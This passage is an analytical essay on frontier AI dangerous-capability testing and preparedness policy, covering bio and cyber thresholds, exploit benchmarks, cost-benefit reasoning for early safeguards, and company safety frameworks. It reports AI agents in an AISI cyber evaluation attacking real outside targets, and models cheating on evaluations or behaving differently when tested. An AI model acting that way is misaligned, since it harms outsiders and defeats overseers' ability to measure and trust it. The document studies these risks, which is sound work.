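The judgement about CB-2 became harder during 2026. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records a change to the threshold, which makes judgements from different times harder to compare.

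In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence, from an exercise in which people used the model for up to 16 hours on difficult research problems. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have completed the task in the time without AI.

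Yet no report from Mythos 5.2 or earlier models had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled, but the plans were still mostly impractical. Feasibility is arguably the more important measure of whether a model can replace a rare expert, since producing an unworkable plan quickly is of little use. But an expert might be able to fix the plan, and then the time saved would matter a great deal.

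Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold. But he objected to the method, because Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion, and each new model brings a modest improvement that seems too small to matter alone. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and doubts that these exercises would reveal this in advance.

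The objection is strongest if the change comes from how people use a model. A team that finds a better way to check a model's suggestions could get much more from it, even after Anthropic has tested and released it. Repeating the exercise with the most successful users' methods might detect some of these gains, but only after those users had found the methods. A numerical threshold would address the complaint about clarity but wouldn't solve this problem.

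Records of actual use also provide evidence, but only after people have access to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Such a case is evidence that people with relevant training seek this kind of help, but it does not show how much further they got with AI than they would have without it.

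### ExploitBench and its replacement

Cyber evaluators can test more of the chain directly, because the practical work happens on a computer, where a model can do it alone. They can also target real software. A working attack on a copy of a browser is strong evidence that the model can attack the same version elsewhere.

ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley published on May 13, 2026, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kummer's *ExploitBench* (2026), a security blog's summary of the benchmark, explains that the scale runs from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview had the best average score on May 18, at 9.90 out of 16.

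Less than four months after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent. The test could no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the presence of test material or its solutions in a model's training data. Descriptions of well-known flaws are easy to find online, so a model might partly remember an attack instead of working it out.

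OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination in the original test may explain some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, and the two explanations can't be separated using the scores alone. Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws, which it could not have remembered from a public description.

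The lower score was therefore not evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the company could not rule out a critical capability. By September 1, 25 days later, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had one. By comparison, the novice trial took almost eight months from its start to its publication.

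Replacement tests also become less useful over time. Later models may train on descriptions of the same 20 flaws, so evaluators need a steady supply of new flaws. Longer tasks can stay useful after short ones have become too easy. Irregular found only small differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges because both already did well, but on its longer attack scenarios Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time and Sol 27 percent. Even so, models can soon solve long tasks too, as happened with Zero Energy.

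### Do undefended networks overstate the danger?

Critics often object that AISI's cyber tests use simulated networks with no live defenders and models without their usual safeguards. Partly for these reasons, Thesis9 concludes that the Zero Energy result does not show that someone with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company.

That conclusion is right, but it concerns the safeguards and defences around a model as well as the model's ability. A developer needs to know what the model could do without safeguards, both to decide how strong they must be and because a thief with the weights could run it without them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because early detection can end an attack.

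*ExploitGym* measures the effect of defences by switching on and off the security protections built into programs and operating systems. It contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120, and the models still had some success with widely used protections switched on. These protections are technical, so the results don't measure how well a model would avoid a human security team.

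Attackers can also look for targets that resemble the easier tests. The quickest successful run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9. If live defenders stopped 99 out of 100 attempts and each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successful break-in would cost about $17,000 on average, which could be worthwhile for a criminal. The 1 percent success rate is invented, and the estimate leaves out the consequences of being caught. Even so, a test without defenders can greatly overstate the chance of success against one well-run company while still identifying a real danger to companies in general.

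Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached its answer before treating a success as evidence of skill. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes both good and bad results less reliable.

### Whether the testers are ready

Dangerous tests need their own protections. In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs but no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could achieve.

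AISI acknowledged that it had once considered this an acceptable risk and had not reviewed that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the activity, but AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. The testers had a preparedness gap too, because a dangerous capability was in use before they had finished the protections for testing it.

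AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It also tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes these changes. By October 1, about two months after the incident, AISI could resume most of its testing. Two months is a little under half the time the cyber time horizon would take to double at the pace AISI had estimated in February.

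Other testers paused at about the same time. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents of its own, and announced on August 31 that it had resumed them. According to OpenAI, Irregular also paused evaluations after a test environment was accidentally left connected to the internet and a model attacked a real website. That summer, OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had a critical cyber capability, and independent results would have been especially useful. The pauses would have widened the preparedness gap only if the slowest protection depended on those results.

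Making these tests more realistic can make them less safe. An attacker would have internet access, so an agent tested without it may appear less capable than it is, but an agent tested with it may harm somebody outside the test. AISI's answer is to control access more finely and intervene during a run, which should preserve some realism but requires more preparation before each evaluation.

Testers also need access to the models, because even a secure test environment cannot provide warning about a model that its operators have not received. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit a model to AISI in September 2026, the second time in a month.

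## The case for preparing before the danger is proved

Tests can leave a model's danger uncertain for months, so developers and governments often have to decide whether to build a protection before they know that they will need it. The argument for building it has four premises:

1. The harm could be severe and hard to reverse.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The protection would come too late if work started only after a warning.
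4. Preparing costs much less than the harm it would avert.

If all four are true of a protection, work on it should start now, because preparing for a danger that does not come (a false alarm) wastes money and effort, while failing to prepare for one that does come (a missed alarm) can do far more harm. The argument has to hold for each protection separately. It could justify better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, without justifying a ban on open-weight models.

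### How well the premises hold up

Some harms are hard to reverse because their cause can't be recalled. An engineered virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, and a developer can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Cyberattacks fit this description less well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) recall that self-copying malware once did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Better browsers, faster patching and payments for reporting flaws eventually made the internet safer.

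But the recovery took years, and it did not undo the harm done in the meantime. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, restoring its computers won't bring back a patient who died while they were down. In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests two meanings of the term, the loss of future choices and the loss of something unique. Publishing a model's weights removes the choice to withhold them later, and a death is the loss of someone unique.

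The probability of harm depends on the capability. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a critical cyber capability, so the open question for cyberattacks is how much damage attackers will do with such models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. For biological weapons, even the capability is in dispute, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

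Those obstacles lower the probability of a successful attack, but not necessarily to a negligible level. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of overcoming each of three obstacles. A single attempt would then have a one in a thousand chance of success, and ten independent attempts a year would bring the annual chance of a successful attack to about 1 percent. That chance could be far lower if few people try.

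The premise about timing is well supported for anything that depends on institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that replacing the people in charge takes months to years. They accept that some work can wait for better AI, and see little point in searching for new drugs by hand just before AI can do it much better. But although AI can draft a treaty in minutes, that doesn't shorten the time governments need to trust each other enough to sign it. A dangerous capability may also arrive before the AI that could help contain it.

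The most disputed premise is that preparation is a small burden. Some preparation takes very little money or effort. The Biden administration proposed a rule, later abandoned, that would have required the largest AI developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. Other measures cause losses that don't appear in a budget, such as useful products that people can't buy or research that they can't publish. The premise is therefore much easier to defend for reporting, training and test environments than for restrictions on who may use a model.

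### How much to spend

A simple rule combines the premises:

**prepare if: probability × damage × share averted by acting early > cost**

The share averted is the extra part of the damage that people prevent by starting now instead of waiting for a warning. If starting later would prevent just as much, the share is zero and there is no reason to hurry. The cost should include lost benefits as well as money.

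Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster has a 5 percent probability and would do $1 trillion of damage, and that early preparation would avert $300 billion of it. The expected saving is 5 percent of $300 billion, so preparation is worth up to $15 billion. A programme that costs $2 billion would break even at a probability of about 0.7 percent.

The result depends as much on the share of damage averted as on the probability, although public debate focuses on the probability. If early action would avert only 3 percent of the damage, the limit falls from $15 billion to $1.5 billion, and the $2 billion programme is no longer worth its cost. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about a programme because they disagree about whether it would work.

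The rule also does not justify spending the whole $15 billion. Perhaps the first $2 billion would avert 25 percent of the damage and another $13 billion would avert only 5 percent more. The first part is worth $12.5 billion and the second only $2.5 billion. A government should then stop after the first part, even though the full $15 billion just meets the limit.

#### Paying in stages

A government may be able to avoid most of the cost by doing part of the work now and the rest only if a warning comes. Suppose it spends $0.2 billion immediately and keeps the other $1.8 billion in reserve. If the chance of a warning is 20 percent, the average cost is:

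**$0.2 billion + 20% × $1.8 billion = $0.56 billion**

That saves $1.44 billion on average compared with building everything now. The plan works only if the government can finish the rest within the warning time. The table uses the same invented disaster and assumes that a warning always comes first and that finishing late loses the whole benefit of early action.

| Plan | Average cost | Average damage averted | Net benefit |
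|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | $2.00 billion | $15.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Build in stages, always finish in time | $0.56 billion | $15.0 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Build in stages, finish in time half the time | $0.56 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.9 billion |

Staging is better only while the chance of finishing late is below about 10 percent, because a modest saving doesn't justify much risk of being late when so much is at stake. If the probability of the disaster were 1 percent instead of 5, staging would still be better with a 48 percent chance of finishing late.

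The first $0.2 billion should go to whatever takes longest, such as recruiting specialists, because starting shorter tasks early would not complete the preparations any sooner.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied a similar problem in conservation since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered how uncertainty about an irreversible project's effects changes the case for it. In their basic model, developing a piece of land is permanent. The landowner can develop it now, or preserve it and decide later, after learning more about the benefits of each choice.

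The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn which kind of forest it is and then choosing the better option is worth 230.

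Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If D is the future benefit of developing, P is the future benefit of preserving and E means the average over what might happen, then:

**option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])**

The first term is the average result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. This difference does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value to a company of being able to postpone an investment.

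Releasing a model's weights, like clearing the forest, can't be undone, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them next year. But waiting is valuable only if useful information arrives during the delay, and the trial with 153 novices came too late for developers to learn much from it about their newest models.

Option value can also be a reason not to act. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because people can't recover money spent on reducing emissions or prevent warming that has already happened. AI policy has the same difficulty, since a law may be hard to repeal and a leaked model is impossible to retrieve. The theory therefore favours preparations that people can expand or abandon cheaply, such as the first stage of the $2 billion programme, over immediate heavy regulation or doing nothing.

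There is less evidence about how large option value is in practice. One study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to wait and learn had a large effect on what they would pay. For AI, better estimates of the damage, or of the share of it that preparation would avert, may well change a decision more than calculating option value precisely.

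### What the precautionary principle adds

Many laws and treaties already direct governments to act before they have proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, written by a group of environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

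In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance because there are risks on every side. For example, a rule against creating any risk would forbid a developer from releasing a model that finds software flaws, because it may help attackers. The rule would also forbid withholding the model, because hospitals may be left with flaws they could have repaired.

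Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they fear dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to trust nature more than new technology and to neglect the side effects of regulation. These habits could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the dangers of AI. A dramatic story about a cyberattack may make the danger seem larger than it is, while someone who has never lived through a severe pandemic may underestimate the danger of one.

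Sunstein accepts a more modest version that treats precaution as insurance. It can make sense to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. His later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies option theory to harms that are irreversible and poorly understood. It argues that regulators facing such harms should buy an "option" to prevent them later. The staged programme's $0.2 billion buys this kind of option, the ability to finish the other protections in time.

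### Objections to the rule

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that for AI catastrophes there is neither a record of past cases nor a set of known rules to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

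A break-even probability reduces this problem, because a government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 3 percent or 8 percent if anything above 0.7 percent is enough. It doesn't help when reasonable estimates lie on both sides of 0.7 percent. But a government that rejects the programme is acting as if the probability multiplied by the share averted were below 0.2 percent, even without a written estimate.

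Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger reply is that we may not even know whether a policy would reduce the danger or increase it. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies could increase it, for example because many products would then share the weaknesses of the same model. In that case the share averted might be negative, and a higher probability of disaster would make the policy worse. This objection is much weaker against measures such as repairing hospital software, which are unlikely to increase the damage from an attack.

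#### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probability by harm can also make a very unlikely disaster dominate every decision. If human extinction is counted as a $10 quadrillion loss, a one in a million chance of it would justify spending $3 billion to cut that risk by 30 percent. Anyone could then get money by describing a terrible enough outcome. Winter and Bullock come close to this reasoning when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI. They write that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, a 5 percent chance of a positive effect would justify it many times over.

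That depends on the size of the effect. A 5 percent chance of saving $10 billion is worth only $500 million, even if the technology is the most important in history. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so treating possible harm as infinite would put infinities on both sides of the calculation and leave it without an answer.

Repeating the calculation with a smaller disaster is a sensible precaution. If the damage were $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the $2 billion programme would break even at 6.7 percent. Anyone who supports the programme only at the larger figure should be able to explain why damage on that scale is plausible.

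#### Rules that outlast their reasons

Preparing early means preparing with less knowledge, and laws are difficult to correct. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, but if he had signed it, legislators would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

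Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions. This makes mistakes easier to correct but gives more power to unelected officials. Legislators could also give a rule an expiry date, so that they have to decide whether it still makes sense. Neither remedy is necessary for a trained team or a secure laboratory, because a government can assign them to a different danger.

#### Benefits that arrive late

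Restrictions can also delay benefits that nobody has yet imagined. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to escape surveillance. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this case to argue that a government should need a strong justification to restrict useful technology because of harms that have not happened.

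The cost rule can include this loss if someone estimates it. If the $2 billion programme also delayed a benefit worth $40 billion a year by six months, its total cost would be $22 billion. That is more than the $15 billion limit, so the programme would do more harm than good. It might still pass if its designers removed the part that caused the delay.

#### Trust lost through false alarms

If a danger has a 5 percent probability, nineteen out of twenty programmes like the one in the example will prepare for something that never comes. Each may be a good decision, but people who hear only the warnings may stop believing them, and the calculation should include that loss of trust. If one false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to prepare for a later danger, and preparing for it would avert $15 billion of damage on average, the false alarm adds an expected cost of $1.5 billion.

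Officials can reduce the loss of trust by explaining from the start that the danger is unlikely and by choosing measures that require little of the public. But they also lose trust if they stay silent about a danger that turns out to be real.

### Three cases from the past

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest example in AI. In February, the company announced that the model could write fairly convincing paragraphs but withheld the largest version, mainly for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before the full release, two researchers published a copy that they had trained themselves.

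In hindsight this looks like a false alarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe GPT-2's output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. The delay did little harm because it lasted only nine months and few people depended on the model. It also let OpenAI keep the option of not releasing the model, which an immediate release would have removed. But critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and sceptics still mention GPT-2 when a company warns about a new model. The loss of trust may have done more harm than the delay.

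The US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 did more damage. In February, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Some advisers preferred to manufacture the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Officials rejected this because they thought influenza might spread faster than they could distribute the vaccine.

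Vaccination began in October, even though the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. The programme vaccinated about 45 million people before the government stopped it in December after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, and later studies found roughly one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

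The decision to make the vaccine was defensible because manufacturing took months and the possible harm was enormous. Vaccinating people was a separate decision with different risks. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the two decisions and for not deciding in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. The officials' worry about speed was reasonable in March, but by October they had seven more months of evidence. The episode supports acting in stages only if someone has the authority to stop between them.

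The year 2000 computer problem arose because many programs stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. It was a different kind of danger because engineers knew when most failures would occur and could test a program by changing its clock, so they did not have to guess at a probability. By common estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on the problem, and January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures.

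Some errors still got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff didn't notice until May. But several countries that had spent relatively little also had few problems. They may have depended less on computers, and many would have benefited from software corrections paid for by companies elsewhere. Their experience still suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary and that people could have repaired less important systems after they failed.

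### The preparedness paradox

After January 2000, many people concluded that the Y2K computer problem had been a hoax. This illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation looks unnecessary afterwards because it prevented the harm that would have justified it. Officials then get little credit and may find it harder to get money to prepare for the next danger.

The paradox can also protect bad programmes, because anyone can claim that their work prevented a disaster. A quiet outcome is consistent with both good preparation and an imaginary danger. Three kinds of evidence can help to distinguish them:

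- **Faults found during preparation.** Engineers found and corrected many real date errors before 2000, so at least part of the danger was genuine.
- **What happened to those who did not prepare.** The countries that spent little on the computer problem are evidence that some of the work elsewhere was excessive.
- **Timing.** The swine flu virus had stopped spreading months before vaccination began, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no pandemic.

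The same tests apply to AI. If a company adds safeguards against biological misuse and no attack follows, that alone doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. Records of dangerous requests the safeguards blocked would be better evidence, especially if investigators could learn what the users did next. Open-weight models with similar abilities but weaker safeguards provide a rough comparison, although different people may use them.

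### What can wait

Two essays from 2025 disagree about how much needs to be done before powerful AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's total research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. To show how this pace would strain human decision-making, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade, in which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

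They ask which problems people could safely leave to a future superintelligence, and they do leave some. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for better AI to help with it. But they identify several reasons to start other work now:

- A problem may arise before AI is good enough to solve it. New weapons and attempts to seize power are examples.
- An opportunity may close. Countries might agree to share the benefits of AI while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader would have little reason to sign.
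- Some work takes years however capable the AI is, such as training officials or building an institution.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject plans that assume a sudden arrival of superintelligence, and they want governments to build resilience, which is the ability to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Many of the measures they recommend would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers.

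The slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in their 2026 essay. They expect the transition to be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help briefly. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan had earlier summarised the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are less reassuring in the 2026 essay, where they complain that the US government has done little even where both sides agree.

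Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and defenders have benefited by using them too. The comparison has weakened since the essay appeared in May 2026. A fuzzer does not plan a break-in, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's hardened network without human help. Defenders can also use such models, but a hospital with no security staff may not be able to act on what the models find.

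The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will bring change, but they support some of the same measures. Screening DNA orders and defending hospitals would both need money and organisation before an attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is also a case for preparing early. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, argues that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary technology, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. The shared measures have a stronger claim to public money than those that depend on one forecast, because they can be justified without settling the argument about speed.

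Open-weight models are harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support them because they spread power and give defenders good tools, but concede that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. In case their predictions about AI are wrong, they advise governments to be ready to change course. Governments can do that for future releases, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. Delaying a release would keep the choice open but leave defenders without a tool they could use today.

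## Commitments that tie safeguards to capability thresholds

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, which sets out what to do if it does. A developer describes a capability threshold in advance and promises to apply stated safeguards if one of its models reaches it. The leading companies have built their frontier safety frameworks around such promises.

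### How the promise works

A complete commitment has six parts:

- a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them;
- a threshold, the level of ability at which that help becomes serious;
- a test schedule, which fixes when the developer checks for the ability;
- a safety margin, so that the developer gets an alarm before a model reaches the threshold;
- a required safeguard;
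- a decision-maker, who judges whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough.

The safety margin has to cover the time needed to build the safeguard plus the longest wait between tests. Suppose a safeguard takes 9 months to build and the developer tests every 3 months. A model could pass the alarm level the day after a test and go unnoticed for nearly 3 months, so that level must be set 12 months of progress below the threshold.

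If the threshold is the ability to complete 8-hour hacking tasks, the right alarm level depends on how quickly the length of task that models can complete doubles. It is about 170 minutes if the length doubles every 8 months, and about 80 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. At the faster rate, a developer that kept its alarm at 170 minutes would have about 7 months between models reaching that level and reaching the threshold, and perhaps only 4 months left after the test that raised the alarm.

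Developers have found the margin hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the number with a requirement to estimate informally how further progress would change the test results.

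### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a much higher bar than the 50 casualties in the California and New York laws. The framework sets two thresholds for each of three abilities:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help |
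| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

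Before OpenAI releases a model with High biological or cyber capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. For a model with High self-improvement capability, OpenAI requires only this protection against theft.

OpenAI must have safeguards while it develops a model at the Critical level, even if it never plans to release the model. Someone could steal the unreleased model, or the model could cause harm by acting on its own inside the company.

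In April 2025, however, OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be. For all three abilities, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. By then OpenAI had tightened its controls and paused some training, but it had not finished specifying the safeguards for a level that Astra had possibly already reached.

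OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but can't block a release.

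The procedure therefore depends heavily on the company's own staff, and even how they are organised is in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

"Sufficiently minimize" leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards give almost no indication of how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Vague wording has already caused a legal dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying and that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and such ambiguity makes a commitment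 hard for anyone else to enforce.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It included filters on requests and answers and better protection of the model weights. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards models several generations away would need.

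The levels were based on a broader promise by Anthropic not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which uses much the same logic as the other two frameworks. It pairs its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with recommended levels of security against theft and with safeguards against misuse. It also uses early-warning tests to detect models that are approaching a threshold.

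### What the promises are good for

The main attraction of an if-then commitment is that developers can set one without forecasting when the danger will arrive. A threshold for helping novices make weapons works equally well whether models reach it in 2027 or 2037. This is an advantage when forecasters move their dates by more than a year between updates. The developer still has to estimate how quickly a model will get from the alarm level to the threshold, and the safeguard can be late if the model gets there faster than estimated.

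These commitments also delay burdensome safeguards until there is some reason for them, which makes the commitments easier for sceptics to accept. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a virus can agree to strict safeguards for models that do, because they expect those safeguards will never apply.

Finally, a deadline can push a company to build safeguards early. A filter is more likely to get engineers and money if a profitable product can't launch until it is ready. Anthropic credits its policy with this effect, reporting that it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with ASL-3.

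Delaying the burden of safeguards is in some tension with building them early. A developer can resolve most of this tension by doing the slowest work in advance and waiting to impose burdensome restrictions until a capability threshold is reached.

### When the tests are ambiguous

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic found with biology. Under precautionary activation, the developer applies the threshold's safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic added this to its policy in October 2024, requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold rather than rely on a fixed list of tests. If they couldn't make that case, the stricter safeguards became due. Under its own framework, OpenAI is similarly supposed to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross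 a threshold, before any formal finding.

The earlier invented example of 1,000 models shows what difference this makes. The first test was positive for 90 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones. If the developer acts on that result, it protects all 90 but restricts the 180 unnecessarily. If it waits for a second positive result, it restricts only 36 harmless models. But the second test misses 9 of the 90 dangerous models, and the other 81 have no protection while the test runs, which would take almost eight months for a trial like the one with 153 novices.

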